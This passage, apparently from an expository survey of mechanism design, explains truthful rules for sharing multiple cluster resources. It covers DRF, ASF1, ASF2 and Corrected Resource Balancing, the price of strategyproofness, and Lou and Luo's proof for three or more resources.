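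**ASF1** multiplies BAL*'s speed by a factor that depends on α. Any positive factor $f(\alpha)$ preserves truthfulness, because a profitable lie can't change α and the factor cancels from the condition. To choose it, Lou and Luo extend the argument that gave BAL its factor of one half. If resource 1 runs out, the minority gains at least $1/(1+f)$ of what it gains in the fair optimum. If resource 2 runs out, the majority gains at least $f/(1+f)$ of its corresponding amount. Both statements hold up to an error of at most $1/n$, and they bound the fair-ratio by the larger of

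$$\frac{2-\alpha}{1+\dfrac{1-\alpha}{1+f}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\dfrac{f\alpha}{1+f}}.$$

A higher $f$ raises the bound on the left and lowers the one on the right, so the best choice makes them equal:

$$f(\alpha)=\frac{2\alpha-\alpha^2}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

The factor is close to zero for a tiny minority, so the rule resembles UNB, and it equals 1 when the groups are the same size, so the rule is identical to BAL*. The resulting fair-ratio is $(1+2\alpha-2\alpha^2)/(1+\alpha-\alpha^2)$, which reaches its maximum of 6/5 when the groups are the same size.

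The worst populations for ASF1 have the same form as those for BAL. One minority user could produce a lot of welfare from the last of resource 1, but the rule still gives part of it to the majority. When resource 1 is this scarce, ρ is close to zero, and a better rule would cut the speed much further.

**ASF2** does this by raising ρ to a power:

$$\theta=\begin{cases}\rho^{\,2-\bar a} & \text{if }\rho\le1,\\ \rho^{\,2-\bar b} & \text{if }\rho\ge1.\end{cases}$$

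Squaring ρ for every population could violate the condition for truthfulness. When users need a lot of both resources, κ is close to 1, which leaves little room for a larger exponent. The exponent therefore varies between 1 and 2 without exceeding κ, and it is close to 2 only when the relevant group's average non-dominant demand is small.

For large populations, ASF2's fair-ratio is $2/(2\sqrt2-1)$, or about 1.094. Its worst case is quite different from those of UNB and BAL. All users are near-pure specialists, with about 29% in the minority. The fair optimum uses both resources fully and reaches a welfare of 2. Here ρ is about 0.41, so ASF2 reduces the speed to about 0.17. Resource 2 runs out while some of resource 1 is idle, and welfare is only 1.828. BAL* reaches the fair optimum for these users, because near-pure specialists don't compete and growth in proportion to the residuals exhausts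 both resources together.

Lou and Luo state that they developed the framework, the condition for truthfulness and ASF1 themselves. For the rest, they used OpenAI's ChatGPT extensively as a research assistant, and checked and rewrote its arguments.

### The rules compared

The fair-ratios below are limits as the number of users grows.

| Rule | Speed θ | Truthful | Fair-ratio for given α | Worst case |
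|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, with no water-filling | Yes | $2-\alpha$ | 2 |
| UNB | 0 | Yes | $1+\alpha$ | 1.5 |
| BAL | $R_1/R_2$ | No | $(4-2\alpha)/(3-\alpha)$ | 1.333 |
| BAL* | $\rho=R_1^*/R_2^*$ | Yes | $(4-2\alpha)/(3-\alpha)$ | 1.333 |
| Hybrid | 0 up to α ≈ 0.268, then ρ | Yes | Lower of UNB and BAL* | 1.268 |
| ASF1 | $f(\alpha)\,\rho$ | Yes | $(1+2\alpha-2\alpha^2)/(1+\alpha-\alpha^2)$ | 1.2 |
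| ASF2 | ρ to a power between 1 and 2 | Yes | At most 1.094 | 1.094 |

A better guarantee doesn't mean more welfare for every population. The next table gives total welfare for three of the examples.

| Rule | Three users | 90 CPU users, 10 memory users | 60 majority users, 40 minority users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | 1.364 | 1.011 | 1.016 |
| UNB | 1.467 | 1.891 | 1.016 |
| BAL | 1.543 | 1.639 | 1.329 |
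| BAL* | 1.525 | 1.637 | 1.328 |
| ASF1 | 1.602 | 1.893 | 1.265 |
| ASF2 | 1.554 | 1.891 | 1.397 |
| Fair optimum | 1.611 | 1.897 | 1.408 |

For the three users, ASF1 comes closest to the fair optimum because its speed, 0.39, happens to be close to the ideal 0.42. ASF2's speed is 0.54 because user 1's fairly high demand for resource 2 limits the exponent to 1.3. With 60 and 40 users, ASF1 does worse than BAL*, the rule it modifies, because ASF1's factor of 0.76 slows the majority's growth even though nearly all the spare capacity is in the majority's dominant resource.

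### Why no speed of this kind can reach the fair optimum

ASF2 can be improved only slightly within its framework. Lou and Luo prove that every rule whose speed depends only on α, $R_1^*$ and $R_2^*$ has a fair-ratio of at least $(191-2\sqrt{514})/135$, or about 1.079, for large populations. The proof doesn't use SP, so giving up SP would not lower this bound.

The proof compares two populations for which these three numbers are identical. In both, two thirds of the users need almost only resource 1, and the remaining third form the minority. In population A, every minority user has demands (1/3, 1). Population B is the same except that one minority user needs almost no resource 1. $R_1^*$ leaves out the smallest non-dominant demand in the group, which is this user's, so the change affects none of the three numbers. The rule must therefore assign the same speed to both populations.

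The best speed differs between populations A and B. Step 1 leaves about 2/9 of resource 1 and 2/3 of resource 2. In population A, the minority needs all of the spare resource 1 to use the spare resource 2, so the best speed is 0 and welfare is 5/3. In population B, the special user can take the spare resource 2 almost by itself, which frees the spare resource 1 for the majority, so the best speed is 1/3 and welfare is 17/9.

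With speeds between 0 and 1/3, the ratio of the fair optimum to the rule's welfare approaches

$$\frac{15\theta+5}{11\theta+5}\ \text{ in population A},\qquad \frac{17}{15+6\theta}\ \text{ in population B}.$$

Raising the speed increases the loss in A and reduces it in B. The larger of the two ratios is smallest when they are equal, at a speed of about 0.126.

| Rule | Speed | Fair optimum ÷ rule, population A | Fair optimum ÷ rule, population B |
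|---|---|---|---|
| UNB | 0 | 1 | 1.133 |
| ASF2 | 0.111 | 1.071 | 1.085 |
| Best single speed | 0.126 | 1.079 | 1.079 |
| ASF1 | 0.208 | 1.114 | 1.046 |
| BAL* | 0.333 | 1.154 | 1 |

The residuals show how much of each resource is left, but not how much of the other resource a group would need to use it. In population B, one user needs almost no resource 1 to use the spare resource 2, and only the individual demands show this. A rule that uses all the reported demands can come much closer to the fair optimum if it limits each user's influence on the result.

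## What truthfulness costs with two resources

If every user reported honestly, a rule could choose the fair optimum. Bei and colleagues measure the loss from ensuring honest reports by the *price of strategyproofness*, the smallest fair-ratio that any rule with SI, EF, PO and SP can achieve. For two resources and many users, they showed only that it lies between 1 and 1.268, the fair-ratio of their Hybrid rule. This did not rule out a truthful rule that always matches the fair optimum. ASF2 lowered the upper bound to 1.094. Lou and Luo then proved that the price is above 1 for every number of users $n$, but that its excess over 1 shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

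### How the fair optimum rewards a lie

Lou and Luo use two users with demands (1, 1/2) and (3/5, 1). The fair optimum uses up both resources and gives utilities of 4/7 and 5/7. If user 1 reports (1, 3/5) instead, the reports become symmetric, and the fair optimum gives each user a utility of 5/8 according to the reports. User 1 then holds 5/8 of resource 1 and 3/8 of resource 2. Its true demands require only 5/16 of resource 2 for a utility of 5/8, so misreporting raises its true utility from 4/7 to 5/8.

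User 1 gains more from a larger misreport. If user 1 reports (1, 5/7), it gets 7/10 and user 2 falls to its guaranteed 1/2. Total welfare is then 1.2, compared with 9/7 (about 1.286) under honest reports.

The equations for the water levels show where the gain comes from. Call the users whose dominant resource is resource 1 the resource-1 group, and the others the resource-2 group. Each resource-1 user raised above $1/n$ holds the amount $p$ of resource 2, and each raised resource-2 user holds the amount $q$ of resource 1. As before, $k$ and $\ell$ count the raised users in the two groups, $U$ and $V$ are their sums of $1/a_i$ and $1/b_j$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the amounts that everyone else leaves. When the fair optimum uses up both resources,

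$$Up+\ell q=c_1,\qquad kp+Vq=c_2.$$

Solving for the dominant share of a raised resource-1 user $i$ gives

$$x_i=\frac{p}{a_i}=\frac{c_1-\ell c_2/V}{1+a_iD},\qquad D=\Big(U-\frac1{a_i}\Big)-\frac{k\ell}{V}.$$

The term $U-1/a_i$ is the sum over the other raised users in the group, so neither $D$ nor the numerator depends on user $i$'s report, as long as the same users stay raised and both resources still run out. If $D$ is negative, reporting a higher $a_i$ shrinks the denominator and raises the user's share. In the example, $D$ is $-3/5$ and the share is $0.4/(1-0.6a_1)$, which rises from 4/7 at $a_1=1/2$ to 5/8 at $a_1=3/5$.

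The two terms of $D$ have opposite effects. Overstating $a_i$ makes a user appear to need more resources than the rest of its group, which lowers its share. But it also draws resource 2 away from the resource-2 group. That group then uses less of resource 1, and some of what it releases goes to the liar. The other $k-1$ raised users each add at least 1 to the positive term, and the negative term is at most $k$, so $D$ is never below $-1$. This limits the incentive to lie to the equivalent of one user, and the rule that Lou and Luo propose removes exactly that amount.

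### Why every truthful rule must lose something

Truthfulness and efficiency conflict more sharply in many other settings. *Efficiency and truthfulness with Leontief preferences* (Nicolo', 2004) considers economies in which people trade what they own. Truthful rules that leave nobody worse off than before trading are generally inefficient in these economies, but fixed-proportion preferences are an exception. DRF, for example, is truthful and Pareto optimal, and it leaves nobody worse off if each user starts with $1/n$ of every resource. But a Pareto optimal allocation need not maximize total welfare, and truthfulness can prevent a rule from doing so.

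Lou and Luo show this for two users with demands (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1). A Pareto-optimal (PO) rule must use up at least one resource. If both users had dominant shares below 2/3, neither resource would be used up, so at least one user has a dominant share of 2/3 or more. Because the demands are symmetric, we can assume it is user 2.

Now let user 2's true demands be $(\varepsilon,1)$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny. By reporting (1/2, 1), user 2 could still obtain a bundle worth at least 2/3. A truthful rule must therefore give it a utility $y$ of at least 2/3 for its honest report. Resource 2 limits user 1's utility $x$, because $x/2+y\le1$, and so

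$$x+y\le 2-y\le\frac43.$$

A fair allocation can achieve higher welfare by giving user 2 only its guaranteed $1/2$ and user 1 nearly all of resource 1. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, its welfare approaches $3/2$, which is $9/8$ times $4/3$.

DRF achieves this bound because, with two users, its welfare ratio never exceeds 9/8 and its fair-ratio cannot exceed its welfare ratio. The price of strategyproofness for two users is therefore exactly 9/8, and no rule with the same four properties has a better worst case than DRF.

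For the case of $n$ users, Lou and Luo add $n-2$ generalists with demands (1, 1) to the two original users. The rule can now give each generalist more than $1/n$ and keep both original users' shares low, but this reduces welfare.

Suppose resource 1 runs out; the case where resource 2 runs out is symmetric. Let $G$ be the generalists' total utility, and let $x$ and $y$ be the utilities of the users with demands (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1), respectively. Then $G+x+y/2=1$, so total welfare is $G+x+y=1+y/2$. The fair optimum gives each of these two users $4/(3n)$, for a total welfare of $1+2/(3n)$. The rule therefore falls short of the fair optimum by $2/(3n)-y/2$, which is close to $2/(3n)$ when $y$ is small.

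Next, change the last user's demands to $(\varepsilon,1)$. SP guarantees this user at least $y$, and SI guarantees the generalists $(n-2)/n$ in total. Since resource 2 has to supply both, the rule's welfare is at most $1+2/n-y$. The fair optimum now approaches $1+1/n$, so a large $y$ is costly here. The fair-ratio is at least as large as each of

$$\frac{1+\frac{2}{3n}}{1+\frac y2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1+\frac1n}{1+\frac2n-y}.$$

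The rule's best choice of $y$, about $10/(9n)$ for large $n$, makes the two equal. Their common value is

$$1+\frac{1}{9n+6}.$$

For 100 users this is about 1.0011. For two users it is 25/24, which is weaker than 9/8 because the general argument does not use the fact that, without generalists, one of the two users must get at least 2/3.

### Corrected Resource Balancing

*Corrected Resource Balancing* (CRB), the truthful rule of Lou and Luo, chooses among the same water-level allocations as the fair optimum. Unlike the speed rules, it takes account of what every user would consume at each pair of levels. The groups' total utilities and their use of the other group's dominant resource are

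$$X(p)=\sum_i x_i,\quad A(p)=\sum_i a_ix_i,\qquad Y(q)=\sum_j y_j,\quad B(q)=\sum_j b_jy_j.$$

The amounts of the two resources in use, which Lou and Luo call the loads, are then

$$T_1=X(p)+B(q),\qquad T_2=A(p)+Y(q).$$

CRB compares these loads after leaving out one raised user's holding of its non-dominant resource from each. The difference is the *balance score*:

$$\Phi(p,q)=(T_2-p)-(T_1-q).$$

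Raising $p$ always lowers the score. It adds at least as much to the load on resource 1 as to the load on resource 2, and it increases the holding left out of $T_2$. Raising $q$ always increases the score, for the same reasons. If two pairs of levels both have a score of zero, one pair must therefore be higher in both $p$ and $q$. The rule works as follows:

1. Give every user a dominant share of $1/n$, and stop if this uses up a resource.
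2. If some feasible pair of water levels has a score of zero, choose the highest such pair. In effect, both levels rise together, keeping the score at zero, until a resource runs out.
3. If every feasible pair has a positive score, raise only the resource-1 group until a resource runs out. If every feasible pair has a negative score, raise only the resource-2 group.

Sorting the points at which users join the raised groups leaves at most $n+1$ combinations of raised users to check, and the whole computation takes time proportional to $n\log n$.

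In the two-user example, the demands are (1, 1/2) and (3/5, 1), so each group has one member. When both users' shares are above 1/2, the amounts left out of the score cancel each user's non-dominant holding, and the score is $y-x$. The rule therefore gives both users the same share, 5/8, at which point resource 1 runs out. Welfare is 5/4, which is 1/28 below the fair optimum of 9/7. If user 1 reports (1, 3/5) instead, it still gets 5/8, so it gains nothing by misreporting.

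The same cancellation occurs for any two users with different dominant resources, so CRB and DRF are identical when $n=2$ but differ when there are more users.

**The three-user example.** With demands (1, 2/5), (1, 1/5) and (1/5, 1), user 1 stays at 1/3 while users 2 and 3 rise. User 1 contributes $2/15-1/3=-1/5$ to the score, so balance requires user 3's share to be 1/5 higher than user 2's. Resource 1 runs out when

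$$\frac13+x_2+\frac15\Big(x_2+\frac15\Big)=1,$$

which gives $x_2=47/90$ and $y_3=13/18$.

| | Fair optimum | CRB |
|---|---|---|
| Two users: utilities | 4/7, 5/7 | 5/8, 5/8 |
| Two users: welfare | 9/7 ≈ 1.286 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| Two users: idle resource 2 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Three users: utilities | 1/3, 37/72, 55/72 | 1/3, 47/90, 13/18 |
| Three users: welfare | 29/18 ≈ 1.611 | 71/45 ≈ 1.578 |
| Three users: idle resource 2 | 0 | 1/25 |

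In the three-user example, CRB loses 1/30 of a unit of welfare, while DRF loses about 1/4. CRB produces more welfare than ASF2 (1.554) but less than ASF1 (1.602).

User 3 can gain by lying if the rule chooses the fair optimum. Claiming to need 2/5 of resource 1 instead of 1/5 would raise user 3's share from 0.764 to 0.797. Under CRB, the same lie lowers user 3's share from 0.722 to 0.619, because balance still ties that share to user 2's and the false demand makes resource 1 run out sooner.

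Balance is sometimes impossible, as when five users have demands (1, 0.9) and five have demands (0.1, 1). Guaranteeing everyone 1/10 uses 95% of resource 2 but only 55% of resource 1. Even if all further growth goes to the resource-1 group, resource 2 runs out with 39% of resource 1 idle, and the score is 0.29. No feasible pair has a lower score, so CRB stops there. It gives the resource-1 users 1/9 each and the others 1/10 each, for a total welfare of 1.056.

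This is also the fair optimum. The resource-2 group has only its guaranteed share, and the resource-1 group gets more than one unit of utility from each unit of resource 2, so shifting any of that resource to the resource-2 group would lower the total. The same reasoning applies to every case without a balanced pair. If only the resource-1 group rises and resource 1 runs out, the score is $T_2-1-p$, which cannot be positive. So if the score is positive, resource 2 has run out, and moving some of it back to the resource-2 group cannot raise welfare. CRB therefore loses welfare only when it imposes balance.

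### Why lying does not pay

CRB satisfies SI and EF because it always selects a water-level allocation, and PO because it always uses up a resource. The proof that it is truthful uses the sign of the balance score. The score is zero when CRB finds a balanced pair, positive when it raises only the resource-1 group, and negative when it raises only the resource-2 group. So the score is at least zero if CRB raises any resource-1 user above $1/n$, and at most zero if it raises any resource-2 user above $1/n$.

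Suppose that a resource-1 user gains by lying. It cannot have claimed a different dominant resource, since it would then get at most $1/n$ of its true dominant resource. The honest outcome also cannot have been $1/n$ for everyone with a resource used up, because the lie would then have made one user better off and nobody worse off.

To gain, the liar must hold more of both resources than it did when honest. Its dominant share is now above $1/n$, so it holds exactly the new water level $p'$ of resource 2. Its honest holding was at least $p$, so $p'>p$, and the rest of its group loses nothing. Since the honest allocation was Pareto optimal, the resource-2 group must have lost, and its level has fallen from $q$ to $q'$.

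The resource-2 group was therefore above its guaranteed share under the honest report, and the resource-1 group is above it after the lie. The score must have been zero or negative before and must be zero or positive now. But every part of the score points the other way:

- Each other resource-1 user contributes $(a_i-1)x_i$, which falls or stays the same as $x_i$ rises.
- Each resource-2 user contributes $(1-b_j)y_j$, which falls or stays the same as $y_j$ falls.
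- The term $+q$ falls.
- The liar's holdings and the term $-p$ together contribute (holding of resource 2) − (holding of resource 1) − $p$. After the lie, the holding of resource 2 equals $p'$ and cancels, leaving only minus the holding of resource 1, which has grown. This part falls too.

The score has therefore fallen strictly, which is a contradiction. The argument for a resource-2 user is the same with the resources swapped.

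The cancellation in the last item is the purpose of the correction. Without it, an overstated need for resource 2 would add to that resource's load, and the rule would restore balance by shrinking the resource-2 group, to the liar's benefit. In the equations for the water levels, when resource 1 runs out, the correction replaces $kp+Vq=c_2$ with

$$(k-1)p+(V+1)q=c_2.$$

The quantity $D$ then becomes $(U-1/a_i)-\ell(k-1)/(V+1)$. Since $U-1/a_i$ is at least $k-1$ and $\ell/(V+1)$ is below 1, $D$ is never negative, and overstating a demand no longer raises the user's share. These equations hold only while the same users stay raised. The proof with the score also covers lies large enough to change who is raised.

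### Why the loss is at most 1/n

If resource 1 runs out under CRB, any fair allocation with higher welfare must give less to the resource-1 group than CRB does. Giving the group more would take resource 1 from the resource-2 users, who need at most one unit of it per unit of utility and so would lose at least as much utility as the group gained.

When the resource-1 group gives up some utility, it releases at most that much of resource 2. The resource-2 group can gain only from what the others release and from what was idle. The net increase in welfare is therefore at most the amount of resource 2 that CRB left idle:

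$$\text{fair optimum}-\text{welfare under CRB}\le 1-T_2.$$

The balance score limits this idle amount. The resource-1 group has utility to give up, so CRB must have raised it above its guaranteed shares, and the score is not negative. With $T_1=1$, this means $T_2-p-1+q\ge0$, and hence

$$1-T_2\le q-p\le q\le\frac1n.$$

The water level $q$ cannot exceed $1/n$, because every resource-1 user already holds at least that much of resource 1. SI makes total welfare at least 1, so the fair-ratio is at most $1+1/n$. If resource 2 runs out instead, the same argument applies with the groups swapped.

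The loss from the correction is thus the idle resource, which never exceeds one equal share. With the 60 majority and 40 minority users, CRB produces 1.404, compared with a fair optimum of 1.408. With the 90 CPU users and 10 memory users, it produces 1.893, and the fair optimum is 1.897.

CRB is also not bound by the limit on speed rules, which cannot have a fair-ratio below 1.079 for large populations. The proof of that limit uses two populations with different load functions, so CRB can divide the growth differently in each, and its shortfall tends to zero in both.

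### How much of the gap remains

The price of strategyproofness for $n$ users is now known to lie between $1+1/(9n+6)$ and $1+1/n$. Both bounds approach 1 at the rate $1/n$, so the price does too, but the constant factor is still unknown. For large $n$, the excess over 1 could be anywhere from about $1/(9n)$ to $1/n$.

CRB cannot reach the lower limit. Suppose there are $n-2$ generalists, one user with demands $(1, 1/2)$ and one with demands $(\varepsilon, 1)$. Balance again gives the last two users equal shares of $4/(3n)$ each, so welfare is $1+2/(3n)$, while the fair optimum approaches $1+1/n$ as $\varepsilon \to 0$. CRB's fair-ratio is therefore at least $1+1/(3n+2)$.

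| Users | Every truthful rule: at least | CRB: at least | CRB: at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 1.0104 | 1.0313 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.0011 | 1.0033 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.0001 | 1.0003 | 1.001 |

Closing the gap would take a better lower bound, a rule that loses less than CRB, or both. Closing it matters little for an operator with a hundred users, because CRB already guarantees a total within 1% of the fair optimum.

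### The price of fairness stays the same

These figures all compare CRB with the fair optimum, which CRB cannot raise. With two specialists and 98 generalists, CRB selects the fair optimum, but its total welfare is only about half of the welfare optimum. CRB's worst-case welfare ratio still approaches 2 as the number of users grows, as it does for every SI rule.

Adding truthfulness to SI and EF reduces welfare only slightly further, even though Parkes and colleagues showed that truthfulness alone can reduce it by a factor of nearly 2. Truthfulness causes that loss by keeping specialists from getting nearly everything, and SI already does the same. An operator that has accepted the loss for the sake of fairness therefore does not incur it again by requiring truthfulness.

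## Why truthful rules cannot improve on DRF's guarantee with three or more resources

With two resources, a truthful rule can come within $1/n$ of the fair optimum. But Lou and Luo prove that with $m\ge3$ resources, every deterministic rule that satisfies SI and SP has a fair-ratio of exactly $m$, meaning it can fall short of that optimum by a factor of $m$. These rules therefore all have the same worst-case guarantee as DRF, which is also the worst that any SI rule can have. Even a rule that splits every resource equally and leaves the unused portions idle does no worse by this measure.

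Parkes and colleagues had already found a loss of a factor of $m$ against the unconstrained optimum, but SI or EF alone can cause that loss. In the populations used to prove the new theorem, the fair optimum is close to $m$, so the price of fairness is close to 1 and almost all the loss comes from truthfulness.

### How the case of three resources was settled

In 2022, Bei and colleagues proved the result for rules with all four properties when there are four or more resources. For three resources, they showed only that the price of strategyproofness lies between 2 and 3. Lou and Luo closed this gap in 2026 with a proof that requires neither EF nor PO. Fithian, Niazadeh and Nuti closed it independently in a working draft, *Solving Open Problems in Operations Research Using AI*. Lou and Luo describe the two arguments as essentially the same.

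Lou and Luo report that both teams developed their proofs with AI assistance and that their own proof came from ChatGPT. The other proof came from a project in which AI agents extract open problems from journal papers, attempt them and check the attempts. Chicago Booth's *Unlocking the Math Behind Better Decisions* reports that the agents solved 26 of 132 problems without human intervention, and that the first solution the team fully vetted concerned fair resource division.

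### The users in the construction

Suppose $n=K^2$ users, for some large $K$, share CPU, memory and bandwidth. One group of $K$ users needs mainly memory, and another group of $K$ needs mainly bandwidth. Users in both groups also need half as much CPU as their main resource. Everyone else needs almost only CPU.

| User | CPU | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority user | 1 | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |
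| Memory user $i$ | 1/2 | 1 | $a_i$ |
| Bandwidth user $i$ | 1/2 | $a_i$ | 1 |
| Light version of memory user $i$ | $1/(2iK)$ | 1 | $a_i/(iK)$ |

The largest of the numbers $a_i$ is $a_K = 1/n^3$, and each is $n^2$ times the one before it. The proof compares populations in which one user in each small group has a "light" demand vector with populations in which one of the small groups has only ordinary users. In a light vector, the user's demands for all resources except the dominant one are divided by $iK$. The light bandwidth user's vector is the one in the last row with memory and bandwidth swapped.

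For each additional resource, the construction adds another group of $K$ users. A user then needs $a_i$ of every resource other than CPU and its own dominant resource.

The two light users can together use nearly all the memory and bandwidth while taking very little CPU from the majority, so total welfare can approach 3. This allocation satisfies SI, but making it envy-free is harder.

Bandwidth is the *auxiliary resource* for the memory group. Its users need hardly any of it, and its purpose in the proof is to prevent envy. Suppose light memory user $i$ holds nearly all the memory. Three sets of users might envy it:

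- A majority user needs $1/n$ of bandwidth per unit of utility. The light user's bundle contains less than $1/n^3$ of bandwidth, so it is worth less than $1/n^2$ to a majority user, who already has $1/n$.
- Memory users with a higher index than $i$ need at least $n^2$ times as much bandwidth as ordinary user $i$. The bundle is worth less than $1/n$ to them too.
- Memory users with a lower index need less bandwidth, so only the CPU in the bundle limits its value to them. It is worth up to $1/(iK)$, which can be well above $1/n$.

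The allocation compensates the last set by raising the utility of all $i-1$ users in it to about $1/(iK)$. Together with the light user, they then hold at most $i\times 1/(2iK)=1/(2K)$ of the CPUs. An equal split would give the group $1/K$ of the CPUs, and its guaranteed utility requires only half of that, which leaves the other half for the compensation for any $i$. This is why the light version's needs shrink in proportion to $1/i$.

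With $K=100$, there are 10,000 users. The fair allocation gives each light user a utility of about 0.97 and the majority a combined utility of 0.98, so total welfare is about 2.92.

### Why a truthful rule cannot follow

Suppose a truthful rule would give light memory user $i$ a utility of $y$. An ordinary memory user $i$ could report the light vector and receive the same bundle, which would give it a utility of $y/(iK)$. Because the rule is truthful, it must give the ordinary user at least $y/(iK)$ for an honest report. Ordinary users need half a unit of CPU per unit of utility, so this user must receive at least $y/(2iK)$ of the CPUs.

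SI reserves all but $2/K$ of the CPUs for the majority. If the rule would give every memory user a utility of at least $y$ in its light version, then in the population where all memory users are ordinary,

$$\frac{y}{2K}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1K\right)\le\frac2K.$$

The sum in brackets is the harmonic number $H_K$, which grows without limit, roughly as $\ln K$. So $y$ is at most $4/H_K$, which tends to zero as $K$ grows. With $K=100$, giving every possible light user a utility of 0.97 would require 0.025 of the CPUs, but at most 0.02 is available.

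This shows that some light memory user gets little, but the proof needs a population in which both light users get little, and the rule's treatment of one may depend on who the other is. A simple count of users does not resolve this, because high-index users use so little CPU that the rule could give about 98% of the memory group a utility of nearly 1 in their light versions and stay within the limit.

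Lou and Luo therefore weight user $i$ by $1/i$. They choose the light user in each group at random, with probability proportional to this weight. Call a light user *well served* if its utility exceeds some threshold $U$. For any fixed choice in the other group, the CPU limit implies that the weights of the users who would be well served add up to at most $4/U$. The chance of choosing one of them is therefore at most $4/(UH_K)$. The same holds for the other group, so the chance that at least one of the two light users is well served is at most

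$$\frac{8}{UH_K}.$$

If $U$ is slightly above $8/H_K$, this chance is below 1, so there is a pair of light users in which neither is well served. For that pair, the majority's total utility is at most 1, the ordinary memory and bandwidth users add at most $4/K$, and the two light users add at most $2U$. As $K$ grows, welfare tends to 1, while the fair optimum tends to 3. With $m$ resources, the threshold is $2(m-1)^2/H_K$, and the ratio tends to $m$.

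Bei and colleagues' earlier proof for four or more resources avoids the weights by giving each small group two auxiliary resources. Users' needs for the first rise with the index, which prevents envy from users with a higher index. Their needs for the second fall with the index, which prevents envy from users with a lower index. Nobody needs compensation, so the proof can reduce the needs of all the light versions by the same factor and use an unweighted count. For three resources, Bei and colleagues used amounts proportional to $1/i$, but with only one small group, so the fair optimum in their construction was close to 2.

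The weighted argument needs a very large number of users because $H_K$ grows slowly. With three resources, it implies a fair-ratio of 2 only for more than $10^{27}$ users, while the older proof gives a fair-ratio of 2 for four resources with about 38,000 users. The demands are also extreme. With only 100 users and $K=10$, the numbers $a_i$ already range from $10^{-42}$ to $10^{-6}$. The theorem rules out a better guarantee over all possible demand vectors, but its proof leaves open what a truthful rule could guarantee if, for example, every demand were a multiple of 0.01.

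### Where the argument fails with two resources

If the cluster has only CPU and memory, the counting argument still holds. SI leaves little CPU for the memory group, so a truthful rule must give some light memory user very little. But the claim that a fair allocation could do much better no longer holds, because there is no auxiliary resource to prevent envy.

With $K=100$, light user 10 needs about 1/2,000 of the CPUs to use nearly all the memory. A majority user holds about 1/10,000 of the CPUs and needs hardly any memory, so it would envy that bundle, as would ordinary memory users with a higher index. EF limits light user 10 to a utility of about 0.2, compared with 0.97 when bandwidth is present.

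For low indices, the limit under EF is about $2i/K$. A truthful rule may also have to give low-index users little, so the fair optimum is low in the same cases. With two resources, EF therefore excludes the allocations that a truthful rule cannot reach. A third resource can make those allocations envy-free, but it does not remove the incentive to lie.

This also shows how much the two-resource result depends on including EF in the benchmark. The best SI allocation for these users has welfare close to 2, with or without bandwidth. If the benchmark required only SI, every truthful SI rule for two resources would have a worst-case ratio of 2, even CRB, which comes within $1/n$ of the fair optimum.

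The third resource does not need to be scarce. If we remove the bandwidth group but keep the majority and the memory group, bandwidth is nobody's dominant resource and nearly all of it stays idle. Yet it still prevents envy, so the fair optimum approaches 2 while a truthful SI rule can produce little more than 1. Bei and colleagues treat a cluster as having two resources if the others can never run out first. This simplification is valid for DRF's fair-ratio of $2-\alpha$, because the proof of its upper bound uses only SI. CRB's guarantee does not carry over in the same way, since even an abundant resource can enlarge the set of envy-free allocations.

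### Randomised rules

Lou and Luo show that randomisation does not help truthful rules here, although it does in some related problems, such as choosing where to build a public facility. They consider rules that satisfy SI for every outcome of the random draw and are *truthful in expectation*, meaning that no user can raise its expected utility by misreporting. This is a weaker requirement than truthfulness for every outcome. The fair-ratio, which now compares the fair optimum with the rule's expected welfare, is still exactly $m$ for every $m\ge3$.

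The proof uses the same populations. If a light user's expected utility is $y$, the corresponding ordinary user's must be at least $y/(iK)$, so the ordinary user holds at least $y/(2iK)$ of the CPU in expectation. With three resources, the expected amount of CPU outside the majority is still at most $2/K$, and the rest of the count is unchanged.

The argument uses only expected amounts, so it also works if SI holds only in expectation. For example, picking a dictator at random gives every user an expected utility of at least $1/n$, but the welfare is only 1 when all demands are positive.

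### Truthful rules with the same guarantee but different welfare

Ghodsi and colleagues asked whether DRF was the only truthful rule with other desirable properties such as PO. Bei and colleagues answer with a large family of rules that satisfy SI, EF, PO and SP for any number of resources. Each rule uses a function $g$ that assigns a number to every bundle and increases whenever all amounts in the bundle increase. The rule first gives every user a dominant share of $1/n$. It then increases the allocations of the users with the lowest value of $g$ together until a resource runs out.

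If $g$ is the largest amount in the bundle, the rule is DRF. If $g$ is the amount of one special resource, the rule generalises UNB, the two-resource rule that raises only the minority.

These rules are truthful for the same reason UNB is, with the value of $g$ in place of the water level. If a lie helped the liar, everyone else would get at least as much as in the honest allocation, so the honest allocation would not be Pareto optimal.

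With three or more resources, every rule in the family has a fair-ratio of $m$. A finer comparison is possible for populations with given characteristics. Let $\sigma$ be the fraction of users whose dominant resource is not the special one, and let $\beta$ be their average demand for the special resource. For large populations, Bei and colleagues find these fair-ratios:

$$\text{UNB:}\quad \max\left\{m-\sigma\beta-(1-\sigma),\ \frac{m-\sigma\beta}{1+\sigma(1-\beta)/\beta}\right\},$$

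$$\text{DRF:}\quad \max\left\{m-\sigma\beta-(1-\sigma),\ (m-\sigma\beta)\big(1-\sigma(1-\beta)\big)\right\}.$$

The first term covers cases in which some other resource runs out, and it is the same for both rules. The second covers cases in which only the special resource runs out. UNB does better there because it favours users who need little of that resource. Its fair-ratio is never higher than DRF's for the same $\sigma$ and $\beta$, and it is sometimes lower, as these values for three resources show:

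| $\sigma$ | $\beta$ | DRF | UNB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.61 | 2.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.49 | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

As $\sigma$ tends to 0 with $\beta$ fixed, both fair-ratios tend to $m$, so UNB has no advantage in the worst case over all populations.

Even when UNB and DRF have the same guarantee, they can produce very different welfare for a particular set of users. Suppose four users have demands (1, 0.1, 0.1), one has (0.1, 1, 0.1) and one has (0.5, 0.1, 1). DRF produces a welfare of 1.304. UNB produces 1.765 if resource 1 is special, because the fifth user can then take most of resource 2. If resource 3 is special, UNB raises the first five users together, resource 1 soon runs out, and welfare is only 1.285. The formulas give UNB and DRF the same fair-ratio in both cases, 2.23 when resource 1 is special and 2.75 when resource 3 is special.

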